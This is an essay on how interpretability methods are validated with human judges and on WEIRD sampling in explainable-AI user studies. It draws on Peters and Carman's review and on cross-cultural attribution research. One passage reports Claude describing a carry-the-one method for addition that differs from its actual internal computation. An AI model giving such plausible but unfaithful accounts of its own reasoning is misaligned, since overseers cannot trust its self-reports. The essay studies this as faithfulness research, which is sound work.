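# Whose understanding counts when interpretability methods are validated on human judges

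## How explanations and feature labels are tested on people

Interpretability research, or explainable AI, is the study of how trained AI models arrive at their outputs and how to explain this in a way people can follow. Its products include explanations of single outputs and short descriptions of what a model's internal parts respond to. Researchers often test the quality of these products in user studies, where they show them to people and record the responses.

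In *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*, Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020) ran one such study on an image-recognition network. Each participant looks at pictures that strongly activate one unit of the network, then sees two new photographs and has to pick the one that also activates the unit strongly. The other photograph hardly activates it. Guessing yields 50% correct, so a score well above that shows that the pictures gave the participant usable information about the unit. If one kind of picture yields higher scores than another, it counts as the better explanation, which makes the participants the judges. Judges with a different language, education or culture might have favored a different kind of picture.

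### What the judges see

Many user studies examine feature attribution, which scores each part of an input (a word, an image patch, a table column) by how much it contributed to the output. The two best-known methods are about ten years old, and Sun (2026), in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, still counts both among the techniques used for language models.

*Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced LIME. The method removes random parts of the input, records the model's output for each altered copy, and fits a simple linear formula to the results, with the copies closest to the original counting most. The formula's weights are the explanation. For a diagnosis of flu, "sneeze" and "headache" might have positive weights and "no fatigue" a negative one.

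*A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) presents SHAP, which borrows a rule from game theory for dividing a joint payoff among players. SHAP adds the parts of the input one at a time, measures how much each one changes the expected prediction, and averages those changes over all possible orders. The resulting contributions add up exactly to the difference between the model's prediction for that input and its average prediction.

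A counterfactual explanation describes a change to the input that would have changed the output. A point counterfactual gives a single value, for instance that the bank's model would have approved the loan had the applicant earned 3,000 euros more, while an interval counterfactual gives a range of values. Röber, Goedhart and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Understanding and Trust in AI*, compared the two with 236 participants who estimated house prices with help from an AI model. Interval counterfactuals brought the estimates significantly closer to the true prices than no explanation did, but point counterfactuals and attribution scores did not. Yet when participants had to predict the model's answer, no type of explanation made a significant difference. Röber and colleagues also cite a count in which only 7% of papers proposing counterfactual methods included any user evaluation.

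Feature labels are short descriptions, usually in English, of what a model's features respond to. Here "feature" means a unit or direction inside the model that responds to some pattern, rather than a part of the input. *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), from the AI company Anthropic, describes features for smallness and oppositeness in the company's model Claude 3.5 Haiku. These features become active whether the prompt is in English, French or Chinese.

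Single neurons often respond to several unrelated things, so researchers look for cleaner features with a sparse autoencoder. This second, smaller network learns to rebuild the model's internal activity from a very wide middle layer in which only a few units may be active at once. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) used a middle layer 64 times as wide as the activity it rebuilt, with 32 units active at a time. Sparse autoencoders often produce tens of thousands of candidate features, too many to label by hand, so researchers collect the passages that activate a feature most and have a language model write the label.

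### Real tasks, simplified tasks and no people at all

In *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017) sorted the ways of evaluating interpretability into three levels, which researchers still use.

Application-grounded evaluation tests an explanation with real users doing the real task. If the explanation is meant to help doctors diagnose a disease, doctors use it to diagnose patients, and the researchers check whether they do better. This evidence is strong but expensive to get.

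Human-grounded evaluation still uses people but simplifies the task so that lay participants can replace specialists. Participants might choose the better of two explanations. They might also do forward simulation, where they get an explanation and an input and predict what the model will do, whether or not the model is right. In counterfactual simulation, they work out what change to the input would alter the output. Borowski's picture test is forward simulation applied to one unit. Ribeiro and colleagues also ran a human-grounded test of LIME. They hired Amazon Mechanical Turk workers with "basic knowledge about religion" to look at explanations and choose which of two classifiers would better tell Christian from atheist texts in the real world.

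In functionally-grounded evaluation, researchers compute a proxy for an explanation's quality, such as how few inputs it mentions, instead of testing it on people. Doshi-Velez and Kim consider this most appropriate once experiments with people have validated the proxy. If a few dozen American crowdworkers supplied that validation, every later paper that uses the metric relies on their judgement, even though it has no participants of its own to describe.

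Automatic scoring of feature labels belongs at this level. A language model, standing in for a human judge, reads the label and has to tell which marked words really activate the feature. Heap and colleagues tried the procedure on networks whose weights they had replaced with random numbers, erasing everything learned. In many settings, especially in the larger models, the labels scored about as well as labels for the trained networks. A good score can come from something as simple as a unit that fires on one particular word, so it does not establish that the label describes anything the model has learned.

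Doshi-Velez and Kim also set a rule that a researcher's claim should match the kind of evaluation behind it. Under that rule, a study with crowdworkers cannot support a claim about doctors. The rule seems to extend naturally from tasks to populations. Their list of factors that may change what explanation a person needs includes expertise, with a clinician and a hospital ethicist as examples of people who want different things. The list, which they call non-exhaustive, does not include culture or language.

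### What a good score means

Researchers can measure understanding by giving people a task with right answers, or they can assess perceived understanding by asking people how well they understand. The results of the two methods can differ.

Relying only on users' ratings can lead researchers to choose the wrong explanation method. In *Evaluating Explainable AI*, Hase and Bansal (2020) had 32 undergraduates predict a model's outputs before and after seeing explanations, and rate the explanations. Users rated explanations that combined four different kinds among the best. But on a task about people's incomes, these combined explanations raised prediction accuracy by 0.33 percentage points, which is indistinguishable from zero, while LIME alone raised it by 11.25.

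More recent evidence suggests that ratings are unreliable when explanations are partly wrong, which is when they would be most useful. In *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026) invented a classifier for wavy line charts, so they knew exactly which stretch of each chart determined its decision. They then showed 200 participants highlights that overlapped that stretch by 100%, 85%, 70% or 55%. Participants were worse at forward simulation at 70% and 55%, and their ratings tracked their accuracy only in the group with fully correct highlights. In practice, users cannot tell whether an explanation is fully correct, so they also cannot tell whether their feeling of understanding is reliable.

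Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, distinguish between an explanation's faithfulness, which is how accurately it reflects the model's actual reasoning process, and its plausibility, which is how convincing it is to people. Anthropic's researchers give an example of an explanation that is plausible but not faithful. When a user asks Claude how it added 36 and 59, Claude describes the schoolbook method of carrying the 1. Inside the model, the researchers found two parallel paths, one for a rough estimate of the sum and one for its exact last digit. Most readers would accept Claude's explanation, even though the model did not do the calculation it describes.

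An accurate explanation can also sound implausible. Ribeiro and colleagues ran LIME on a religion classifier with 94% accuracy on its test data and found that it relied on words like "Posting" and "Host", which came from the headers of old newsgroup messages. These words are an absurd reason to call a text atheist, so a judge who rates explanations by how sensible they sound would give this one a low rating even though it correctly describes what the classifier did.

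Jacovi and Goldberg conclude that human judgement should play no part in tests of faithfulness, since people who already understood the model would not need the explanation. They list the SHAP paper among works that conflate faithfulness with plausibility, and its user study shows why. Lundberg and Lee told 52 people a story about three men who together earn as many dollars as the highest of their scores. The men score 5, 4 and 0, so they earn $5, and the participants had to divide the credit. Shapley's rule gives each man the average of what he adds to the total across every order in which the three could arrive. The first man adds $5 if he arrives before the second and $1 if he arrives after, so he gets $3. The second adds either nothing or $4, so he gets $2, and the third gets nothing. The participants' most common answers agreed with SHAP much better than with rival methods, which is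 a finding about plausibility. Someone who thought the top scorer earned all the money, or that partners should share equally, would have counted against SHAP even though the mathematics was the same. In *Explainable AI for Trees* (2019), a follow-up, the judges of "human intuition" were 33 English-speaking people in the United States.

This objection applies less to forward simulation, because participants' predictions are checked against the model's real output. It still applies somewhat, since some of Baer's participants predicted the classifier's output correctly but described the wrong pattern when asked what it had used.

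### When a result holds for other people

Judges of AI explanations, like the people psychologists study most, are mostly WEIRD (Western, educated, industrialized, rich and democratic). That does not by itself mean other people would answer differently. Judges also vary in ways other than culture, such as technical training. For one test, Ribeiro and colleagues wanted people who would notice that a classifier was telling wolves from huskies by the snow in the background. They picked 27 graduate students who had taken a machine learning course, reasoning that the task required familiarity with such accidental correlations.

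A simple model helps to keep apart the ways in which populations can differ. Write *m* for a method of explanation and *p* for a population:

score(*m*, *p*) = overall mean + method effect(*m*) + population effect(*p*) + interaction(*m*, *p*)

The method effect is how much better or worse a method does on average. The population effect is how much higher or lower a group scores regardless of the method. The interaction is the remaining part of a score, which is specific to one pairing of method and group. Suppose two methods, A and B, produce these invented percentages of correct answers in a forward simulation test.

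| | Population 1 | Population 2 | Population 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Method A | 80 | 65 | 60 |
| Method B | 70 | 55 | 68 |
| A minus B | +10 | +10 | −8 |

In the first two populations, the overall mean is 67.5% correct. Method A is 5 points above that mean and B is 5 below, population 1 is 7.5 points above and population 2 is 7.5 below, and the interaction is zero. This is a population difference: population 2 finds the test harder with both methods, but A still leads by 10 points. The claim "A beats B" therefore holds in both populations, but the claim "people understand A" may not. If understanding means at least 75% correct, only population 1 understands A. With two possible answers, B's 55% in population 2 is barely better than the 50% expected from guessing.

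The other claim fails in population 3, where B leads by 8 points. The ranking has reversed, so anyone who chose A based on the first two groups has given this one the worse method. Across all three populations, the interaction terms for A are +3, +3 and −6, and A's average lead shrinks to 4 points, which doesn't match the result in any group.

An interaction can change the size of a lead without reversing the ranking. If A had scored 70 in population 3, its lead would have been 2 points, so A would still have beaten B, but not by 10 points. The scale can also cause small changes in a lead, for instance when scores bunch up near 100%. Rescaling that preserves the order of the scores cannot undo a reversal.

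Röber and colleagues found that men made larger errors than women in the housing task, even after adjustment for education and age. This is a difference in overall accuracy. Whether interval explanations help women more than men depends on the interaction, which is the difference between the explanations' effect for women and their effect for men. With two methods, two populations and separate participants in four equal groups, the interaction's standard error is twice that of the average difference between the methods. Researchers need about four times as many people to measure it equally well, so a small study that finds no interaction is weak evidence that none exists.

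All of this concerns whether a result transfers to other people, an empirical question that enough data can answer. Whose understanding an explanation should serve is a normative question, so the table can't settle it. Suppose population 1 consists of engineers and population 3 of patients, and a hospital can install only one method. Averaging the scores requires weighting the two populations. A has the higher average if population 3 gets less than five ninths of the total weight, and B does if it gets more. Someone has to choose those weights or name the explanation's intended reader. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) from a user perspective* (Haque, Islam and Mikalef, 2022) quotes a definition of explainable AI that begins "given an audience", so whoever applies the definition must choose the audience.

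## Who the participants have been: a review of 206 user studies

We can't tell whether a result holds for other people without knowing whom the researchers tested. For *Cultural Bias in Explainable AI Research*, the philosophers Peters and Carman (2024) reviewed 206 papers with user studies of AI explanations to find out whom the field as a whole had tested. They recorded which countries the participants came from and whether the researchers drew conclusions about those participants or about people in general.

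### How they chose and coded the papers

In July 2022 Peters and Carman searched Scopus, Web of Science and the preprint server arXiv for papers that combined a term for explainable AI with one such as "end user" or "consumer". They got 2,523 results, or 1,988 without duplicates. To be included, a paper had to be in English, date from January 2012 or later, and report a study that asked more than five people about explanations of an AI system's decisions. Most of the rejected papers were either technical (1,270) or theoretical papers, guidelines and similar work (446). Screening left 192 papers, and Peters and Carman found 14 more through citations. All but 11 of the 206 appeared in 2019 or later.

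The most delicate part of the coding was judging how far each paper generalized. A paper's conclusions counted as restricted if they referred only to the study's own participants or population throughout, for example by using the phrase "our participants" or reporting results in the past tense. A single broader claim about results, such as "users prefer X", made the paper unrestricted, even if the rest of it was careful.

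The usual measure of agreement between coders is Cohen's kappa, which is 0 if two people agree no more often than they would by chance and 1 if they always agree. Peters and Carman's kappas with each other ranged from 0.71 to 0.90. Two outside researchers also coded the scope of conclusions for a quarter of the papers, with kappas of 0.66 and 0.74. If about 70% of papers are unrestricted, two people coding at random at that rate would agree on 58% of them, so these kappas correspond to agreement on roughly 86% and 89%. That is tolerable for a judgement of this kind, but it leaves the review's percentages slightly uncertain.

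### Where the participants came from

In 193 of the 206 papers (93.7%), Peters and Carman found no sign that the researchers had considered cultural differences in how people respond to explanations. In 99 papers (48.1%), they could not find out where the participants lived. The other 107 papers mentioned the United States 53 times, the United Kingdom 13 times, Germany 12 times, China five times, India four times, Japan twice and South Korea once. One paper gave "Africa" without naming a country.

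Of these 107 papers, 87 (81.3%) had only WEIRD participants, 11 had mixed samples and nine had only non-WEIRD participants. Unrestricted conclusions appeared in 75 of the 107 (70.1%).

The 81.3% covers only the 107 papers that gave a country, leaving out the other 99. WEIRD-only sampling is confirmed for 87 of all 206 papers, or 42%. If all 99 also had only WEIRD participants, the share would be 90%. The true figure is probably closer to 90% than to 42%, because 60 of the 206 papers recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small paid online tasks, and about 80% of its workers were American according to research that Peters and Carman cite. But this is a guess about missing data. Peters and Carman write in their abstract that most of the studies sampled only Western populations, which is true of the 107 papers but unproven for all 206.

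Peters and Carman also compare their figure of 81.3% with those for neighboring fields. *WEIRD ICWSM* (2024) cites a count in which 73% of 3,269 papers from CHI, the main conference on human-computer interaction, focused on Western populations. Peters and Carman suggest that explainable AI may be worse. But their figure comes from only 107 papers and has a margin of error of about seven points either way, so the gap could be small.

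### Do broader claims come with broader samples?

Broad conclusions would be less worrying if they were based on more varied samples. The table below shows the share of unrestricted papers for each kind of sample, calculated from Peters and Carman's counts. The last column gives the range of underlying rates consistent with each count, if we treat the papers as a random draw from a larger literature.

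| Participants | Papers | Unrestricted | Share | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only WEIRD | 87 | 63 | 72% | 62–81% |
| Mixed | 11 | 7 | 64% | 35–85% |
| Only non-WEIRD | 9 | 5 | 56% | 27–81% |
| All with a known country | 107 | 75 | 70% | 61–78% |

The groups are far too small to show that researchers who test Westerners generalize more freely than those who test other people. If one more of the 11 mixed papers had been unrestricted, their share would have risen to 73%, level with the WEIRD-only papers. Two more among the nine non-WEIRD papers would have raised that group's share to 78%.

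The same problem affects Peters and Carman's own test. They reasoned that if researchers backed up broad claims with diverse samples, mixed samples should be more common among unrestricted papers. Mixed samples appeared in 7 of the 75 unrestricted papers and 4 of the 32 restricted ones, and the difference was not significant (p = 0.51). But with only 11 mixed papers, the test could have missed a fairly strong link between broad claims and mixed samples. The raw counts are more informative. 63 papers drew broad conclusions from WEIRD-only samples, and 56 of the 75 unrestricted papers had participants from a single country or region.

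A year earlier, Peters and Carman (2023), in *Unjustified Sample Sizes and Generalizations in Explainable AI Research*, had asked the same question about the number of participants. Of 220 papers, 194 (88.2%) gave no reason for their sample size, and 150 (68.2%) had unrestricted conclusions. Among the 126 quantitative papers, those with unrestricted conclusions did not have significantly larger samples (p = .061), but the difference became significant when Peters and Carman excluded papers that had not been peer reviewed (p = .027). So there is some evidence that researchers who draw broader conclusions also test more people. But a larger sample only gives a more precise answer about the population it comes from. A study of a thousand Americans can't show whether the method that works better for them also works better for Koreans.

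The two reviews are not independent evidence. Both started from the same 2,523 search results, and removing the 14 papers that had not been peer reviewed from the earlier set also leaves 206. Of those 206, 143 drew unrestricted conclusions. If these are the same 206 papers as in the later review, 68 of the 99 that gave no country drew unrestricted conclusions (69%), almost exactly the rate among the papers that did give one.

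### What other reviewers noticed

Peters and Carman ran a second search in September 2022 for reviews of user studies of AI explanations, because reviewers who read dozens of studies are well placed to notice that the participants are much alike. They found 34 reviews. In 28 of them the reviewers did not mention that people's needs might vary with culture, and in 32 they did not comment on WEIRD sampling. Only one review warned against overgeneralizing, and Peters and Carman found an overgeneralization in that one too. Of the 34 reviews, 28 contained unrestricted conclusions, such as "Humans lose trust in the explanation when soundness is low."

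The reviewers who looked beyond the West found few papers. Okolo, Dell and Vashistha (2022), in *Making AI Explainable in the Global South*, searched in 2021 for work on explainable AI in the Global South, which broadly means Africa, Latin America and much of Asia. They found 16 papers, all from 2019 to 2021, while Google Scholar listed about 18,000 papers on explainable AI for the same three years.

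Most of the 16 papers did not involve people. Thirteen applied a technical method, usually SHAP or LIME, to a model, using at least some local data. Only three papers engaged with the intended users, and only one team tried to put its system into use. In one of the three, researchers at IBM in India worked with a fashion house to build a tool for forecasting clothing sales, consulting its designers and buyers during development and surveying them afterward. Another reported interviews with community health workers in rural India.

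Six of the 16 papers concerned India, and only one concerned Africa specifically. Okolo and colleagues attributed India's lead to its many universities and industry laboratories. Their search terms may have contributed, since they included "India" but not "China", "Brazil" or "Nigeria". The search terms can't explain the shortage of African work, because they also included "Africa", "Kenya" and "South Africa". *Cultural Considerations in AI Systems for the Global South*, a later review by Anuyah, Wan and colleagues, covered AI design in general rather than explanations and included only twelve papers.

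### How serious is a broad conclusion?

Peters and Carman's coding rule is strict, since a single broad claim makes a paper count as unrestricted. Suppose a paper contains 20 sentences about its results, and the researchers have a 5% chance of slipping into a phrase like "users prefer" in each. If the slips are independent, 64% of such papers would count as unrestricted. Peters and Carman reply that researchers revise a manuscript several times, so a broad claim that survives is probably one they stand by. That may give revision too much credit, since many people write abstracts in the present tense out of habit.

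The rule also depends heavily on grammar. One of the review's examples of an unrestricted conclusion is that users "are more interested in solutions to errors" than in why the errors happened. The restricted version changes "are" to "were". An engineer who reads either sentence would probably build the same product. The 70.1% therefore measures how researchers write, and the share who believe their results hold for everyone may be lower.

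Country is also a rough stand-in for culture, as Peters and Carman acknowledge. The papers usually offered no other clue, and Peters and Carman cite research in which ethnicity and similar groupings explained very little beyond what nationality explained. But the label WEIRD covers education and wealth as well as geography, and they assigned it by country or region alone. An American who left school at 16 therefore counts as WEIRD, and a software engineer in Bangalore does not. Schooling might matter more than nationality when people read an explanation full of bar charts and probabilities.

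The most important objection is that a narrow sample undermines a conclusion only if the people left out would have responded differently. A claim that one method beats another fails only if including them would have changed the ranking. Peters and Carman accept that generalizing from WEIRD participants can be justified. But they argue that researchers who assume people everywhere are alike in some respect should say so and give a reason, and they found no sign of such a reason in more than 90% of the papers. They call a generalization hasty if it goes beyond the evidence and justification the researchers provide, whether or not it is true.

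No paper defends every assumption of this sort, such as the assumption that participants' height is irrelevant. So the argument needs a separate reason to think that culture matters more than height, and Peters and Carman take theirs from psychological research on whether people explain behavior by inner or outer causes. They say that nobody had yet tested whether these findings carry over to explanations of AI, including in the 206 papers they reviewed. Their review is good evidence that researchers have not checked whether results transfer, but it does not show how many would fail to.

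### Constraints on generality

Peters and Carman advise researchers, in part, to write "US users" or "many participants" and to use the past tense. These changes would lower the count of unrestricted papers without adding information about who understands what.

A "constraints on generality" statement is more useful than reporting findings in the past tense, because it can give other researchers a prediction to test. The psychologists Daniel Simons, Yuichi Shoda and Stephen Lindsay proposed in 2017 that all empirical papers include one, in which researchers specify the population they studied and explain why they think the sample represents that population or a broader one. Röber and colleagues, for example, recruited the participants in their house-price experiment through Mechanical Turk and required fluent English. All but three of the participants had a university degree. The paper reports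 the participants' age, gender and education but not their country. A constraints statement might add where the participants lived, predict that interval counterfactuals will also help other graduates who are used to reading price ranges, and make no prediction for people with little schooling.

For researchers who want to study culture directly, Peters and Carman suggest recording each participant's nationality, ethnicity, country of residence and home language, along with answers to a few validated questions about individualism. A regression can then show which of these best predicts how people respond, so researchers don't have to assume that culture means country. In their 2023 paper, they also ask researchers to find out about participants' technical background. Of 152 studies meant to test lay users, 107 contained no sign that anyone had checked whether the participants were lay people.

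The experiment in *Can AI Help Explain AI?* (2026) shows why that check is worth making. It measured how often participants used explainable-AI tools and found that most did so at least weekly, so the paper concluded that the sample could not be described as new to such tools. People who used them more often also reported understanding the explanations better (r = 0.38). This need not change how the explanations rank, but a claim that "users understand this" could easily be false for people who had never seen such a tool.

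### Finding participants elsewhere

Peters and Carman recommend recruiting through Prolific, a crowdwork platform for research, or LabintheWild, which was designed to reduce WEIRD sampling. They cite comparisons in which Prolific participants were more diverse, attentive and honest than those on Mechanical Turk, but only 19 of the 206 papers used Prolific.

Switching platforms helps less than one might hope. *SCOOTER* (2025), which presents a method for having people evaluate images made to fool AI models, recruited on Prolific and ended up with a noticeable surplus of South Africans, few Asian citizens and few speakers of Turkic or Sino-Tibetan languages. *Human-centered explanation does not fit all* (2025) also used Prolific but accepted only residents of the United States, and 77% of the 698 responses it analyzed came from white participants. Readers of that paper at least know whom the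 result describes. Prolific lets researchers export participants' nationality, country of birth and country of residence, so reporting them takes little extra work.

People in China are particularly hard to include in these studies. *The User-first Approach to AI Ethics* (2025), which compares preferences for ethical principles in AI, recruited 634 people in the United States, Germany and Australia on Prolific, but used another platform, Credamo, for 205 people in China. Any difference in the Chinese answers could therefore come from the country or from the sort of person who signs up to Credamo. *Humanlike AI Design Increases Anthropomorphism but Yields Divergent Outcomes* (2025) recruited 1,100 people across five continents to talk to a chatbot. The researchers had also planned a Chinese sample, but dropped it because China blocked access to the model.

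### Has reporting improved since 2022?

There is little sign that reporting on participants has improved, although no one seems to have repeated Peters and Carman's coding on later papers. *Human-Centered Explainability in Interactive Information Systems* (2025) covers 121 user studies. Researchers did not report participants' ages in 61 of these studies or gender in 65, and they described what participants knew about AI in only 34 (28%). In Peters and Carman's set, 30% of the studies of lay users included some check of technical background. The two percentages are not directly comparable because they use different definitions and different mixes of studies.

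The surveys find the same preference for convenient participants. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) reports that the vast majority of studies recruit non-experts, and that most reports lack some of the information about expertise needed to compare results. It recommends that researchers report expertise more fully and repeat existing studies with different target groups. Some papers also still describe narrow samples in broad terms. In its subtitle, *When concept-based XAI is imprecise* (2025) asks whether "people" can distinguish two kinds of error in an explanation, but its participants were 33 German speakers from one university's pool in Dresden.

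Psychology, where the criticism of WEIRD samples began, has not solved the problem either. *WEIRD but Also Inconsistent* (Petrutiu, Birney and colleagues, 2026) examined 1,293 samples in British Psychological Society journals from 2021 to 2023 and found that researchers still relied too heavily on Western participants.

Research on trust in AI is much less Western than the studies in Peters and Carman's review, so researchers can evidently find participants outside the West. One count by country lists 146 trust studies for the United States, 121 for China, 50 for India, 31 for Germany and 30 for South Korea. In Peters and Carman's review, the United States led China by 53 to 5. The narrower literature on trust in human-like robots and other agents is also fairly mixed. *Would You Rely on an Eerie Agent?* (2025) lists 16 studies with American participants, 15 with European participants and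 12 with Asian participants. Tampere University's *New study examines trust in artificial intelligence and its developers* describes a 2024 survey of 11,259 people in twelve countries.

In the trust literature, 51 of the 87 studies on whether an AI's perceived capability affects trust took place in Asia, but only seven of the 39 studies on explainability did. Of the other explainability studies, 14 were in Europe, 13 were in North America and five were not assigned to a region. None were in Africa or South America.

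## How people in different cultures explain behaviour

Peters and Carman expect many people outside the West to respond differently to AI explanations, because psychologists have found cultural differences in how people explain human behavior. Some of those findings are 40 years old, and attempts to repeat or extend them have had mixed results.

### Personality or circumstances

If a man robs a bank, one person may say that he was greedy and another that he had lost his job. Psychologists call greed a dispositional explanation, because it is a trait of the man himself, and unemployment a situational one. In 1977 the American psychologist Lee Ross argued that people give dispositional explanations too readily, even when circumstances explain the behaviour better. He called this the fundamental attribution error.

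Joan Miller (1984), in *Culture and the Development of Everyday Social Explanation*, compared Hindus in Mysore, India, with Americans in Chicago. She asked them to describe two good deeds and two bad ones, and to say why the person had acted that way. An article for general readers, Goethe-Institut's *The Fundamental Error of Lee Ross*, gives these figures for bad deeds:

| Explanations citing | Americans | Indians |
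|---|---|---|
| Personality | 45% | 15% |
| Context | 15% | 32% |
| Neither | 40% | 53% |

Americans cited personality three times as often as context, while Indians cited context about twice as often as personality. The "neither" row is large partly because Miller coded passing states of mind, such as shock or confusion, separately from lasting traits.

Children of 8 and 11 gave similar answers in the two countries. American children of those ages cited personality in 13% of their explanations, and American 15-year-olds did so in 30%. People therefore seem to learn to explain behaviour by personality as they grow up.

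To check whether the Indians had simply described different kinds of events, Miller gave American students some of the Indian stories, with details such as rupees changed to dollars. *The impact of culture on mindreading* (Lavelle, 2019) retells one in which an attorney has a motorcycle accident on his way to court and his passenger is hurt. He takes the passenger to hospital and leaves for court without waiting for a diagnosis, and the passenger later dies. An Indian adult pointed to the attorney's duty to his client and added that the injuries might not have looked serious. An American called the attorney irresponsible and aggressive about his career, although the story didn't describe his character. Yet both also mentioned his state of mind. The Indian thought he might have been nervous or confused, and the American thought he was in shock.

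Morris and Peng (1994), in *Culture and Cause*, found a similar difference between Americans and Chinese. High school students watched cartoons of fish swimming around one another. Chinese students were more likely than Americans to attribute one fish's movements to the other fish. The two groups did not differ when they watched physical events.

Morris and Peng also compared newspaper reports of two mass shootings in the United States, one by a Chinese physics student who had lost an award competition and one by an Irish-American postal worker who had lost his job. English-language papers wrote of "a very bad temper", while Chinese-language papers reported that the student "did not get along with his advisor". From these reports the psychologists drew up a list of 28 possible causes, 9 dispositional and 19 situational, and asked American and Chinese physics graduate students to rate how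 important each was. The Americans rated the dispositional causes higher than the Chinese students did, and the situational causes lower.

### Holistic and analytic thinking

Nisbett, Peng and colleagues (2001), in *Culture and Systems of Thought*, proposed that such differences come from two broad styles of thinking. In holistic thinking, which they consider more common in East Asia, people attend to the whole context and explain an event by the relationships between an object and its surroundings. In analytic thinking, which they consider more common in the West, people separate the object from its context, categorise it by its attributes and explain its behaviour using rules about the category.

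One experiment they review bears fairly directly on AI explanations. Participants read a detective story and a long list of facts, then marked the facts they considered irrelevant to solving the case. Koreans marked far fewer than European Americans did, with Asian Americans in between. Methods like LIME often show users only the few most important factors. A reader who expects an event to have many causes might find such a short list incomplete.

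Most of this research compares cultural groups that also speak different languages, so a difference between them could come from the language of the test. Ji, Zhang and Nisbett (2004), in *Is It Culture or Is It Language?*, separated culture from language by testing Chinese people who also spoke English. Participants saw three words, such as "monkey", "panda" and "bananas", and chose the two most closely related. Pairing the monkey with the panda counted as categorical, because both are animals, and pairing it with the bananas counted as relational, because monkeys eat them. Each participant's score was the number of relational choices minus the number of categorical ones across ten such sets.

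The participants were 43 European Americans, 131 Chinese students at the University of Michigan and 119 students in Beijing. Ji and colleagues assigned the Chinese students at random to a test in Chinese or in English. Their average scores were:

| Chinese participants | Tested in Chinese | Tested in English |
|---|---|---|
| From the mainland, in Beijing | 3.24 | 1.63 |
| From the mainland, in Michigan | 4.64 | −0.73 |
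| From Hong Kong, in Michigan | 1.31 | 0.50 |
| From Singapore, in Michigan | 1.38 | −0.38 |

The European Americans clearly preferred categories, so their average was below zero. Chinese students in Michigan scored significantly higher even when both groups took the test in English, so language alone can't explain the difference.

But language made a large difference for mainland students in Michigan, who scored more than five points lower in English than in Chinese. The scores of students from Hong Kong and Singapore did not change significantly. Ji and colleagues think the groups differed because children in Hong Kong and Singapore learn English early and use it daily, while most mainlanders learn it later, at school, and so associate it with a separate set of ideas.

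The word sets allowed more relational pairs than categorical ones (14 against 11), so someone choosing at random would have scored +1 on average, which is close to the scores from Hong Kong. A positive score is therefore weak evidence of a preference for relational pairs, but the groups can still be compared because everyone saw the same words. In a second study, with balanced word sets, 57 students in Beijing and 59 in Hong Kong took the test in both languages about two weeks apart. This time the students in Hong Kong clearly preferred relational pairs in both languages, and again only the mainlanders' answers depended on the language.

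When researchers test AI explanations on Americans reading English and mainland Chinese participants reading translations, a difference in the two groups' responses could come from culture, language or both. If everyone reads English, the researchers may underestimate how differently the Chinese participants would respond in their own language.

### Results that don't fit

Morris and Peng surveyed Chinese graduate students in the United States, who are an unusual group of Chinese people. As foreigners with little money and few connections, they may notice outside pressures more than people at home do. Four psychologists at National Taiwan University raised this objection and repeated the survey in Taiwan (Lien 連, Chu 朱 and colleagues, 2006). Their paper's title, *華人沒有基本與終極歸因偏誤嗎？*, asks whether Chinese people really are free of the fundamental attribution error.

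Lien and colleagues gave 88 Taiwanese students the stories of the two shootings, swapping the killers' nationalities in half of the copies. On a scale from 1 to 7, the students rated dispositional causes higher than situational ones, with averages of 4.08 and 3.77. Dispositional causes averaged 4.56 for the student's crime and 3.61 for the postal worker's, and the killer's nationality made no significant difference to those ratings. Since the study included no Americans, it leaves open whether Americans might have rated dispositional causes even higher. But the result counts against the stronger claim that Chinese people generally favor situational explanations.

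People can notice the situation and still not use it to explain an act, perhaps because some circumstances encourage the act and others discourage it. Poverty may make a robbery seem to reflect the robber's personality less, but a strong norm against harming one's teacher makes killing a teacher seem to reflect the killer's personality more, because the killer had to overcome that norm. People who are highly sensitive to social norms might therefore blame personality more for some crimes.

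The boundary between person and situation is also less clear than the ratings suggest. Lien and colleagues asked half of their students to classify the 28 causes themselves, and more than 70% of those students placed three of Morris and Peng's situational causes under personality.

Explanations can vary just as much within one university. In a second study, Lien and colleagues asked students why James Soong had lost Taiwan's presidential election in 2000. His supporters rated his personal qualities as a cause at an average of 58 on a scale from 0 to 100, and the other students rated them at 69.

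Lien and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which students in Taiwan and Hong Kong did not differ significantly from Americans in how far they took someone's behavior to reflect that person's attitudes or abilities. The evidence from children is also mixed. In *Culture, causal attributions, and development*, researchers showed 110 Chinese children aged 4 and 6 a series of actions, asked why the person had done them, and compared the answers with those of American children from an earlier study. Explanations that cited the person became more common with age only in the United States, as Miller's results would suggest. But only the American children responded to evidence that the situation was the cause, which is the reverse of what one would expect if growing up in China drew attention to circumstances.

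*Many Labs 2* (2018) provides the broadest evidence against large cultural differences. Richard Klein and colleagues repeated 28 psychological experiments with 15,305 people from 36 countries and territories, and about half of the effects replicated. Results differed significantly between samples for 11 of the 28 effects, but the variation was mostly slight and was moderate for only one. WEIRD and less WEIRD samples gave similar results overall, and the results depended much more on the effect being tested than on who took part.

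This low variation is fairly encouraging for interpretability research, because many of the 28 experiments compared responses to two versions of a task, much as a user study compares two kinds of explanation. But it is partly a result of the failed replications, since an effect that doesn't exist anywhere can't differ between countries. Klein and colleagues found most of the variation among the larger effects. Many of their participants were university students, who may differ less between countries than the general population does. And none of the 28 experiments tested how people respond to explanations of AI.

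### Doubts about the categories

The term WEIRD comes from Joseph Henrich, Steven Heine and Ara Norenzayan, who argued in *The Weirdest People in the World?* (2010) that the people psychologists study most are often unusual by world standards. One of their examples was the Müller-Lyer illusion, in which a line with arrowheads pointing outward looks shorter than an equally long line with arrowheads pointing inward. In data from the 1960s, American students saw the lines as equal only when the shorter-looking one was about a fifth longer, while San foragers in southern Africa were hardly affected. A popular theory was that people learn the illusion by living among buildings with straight edges and corners.

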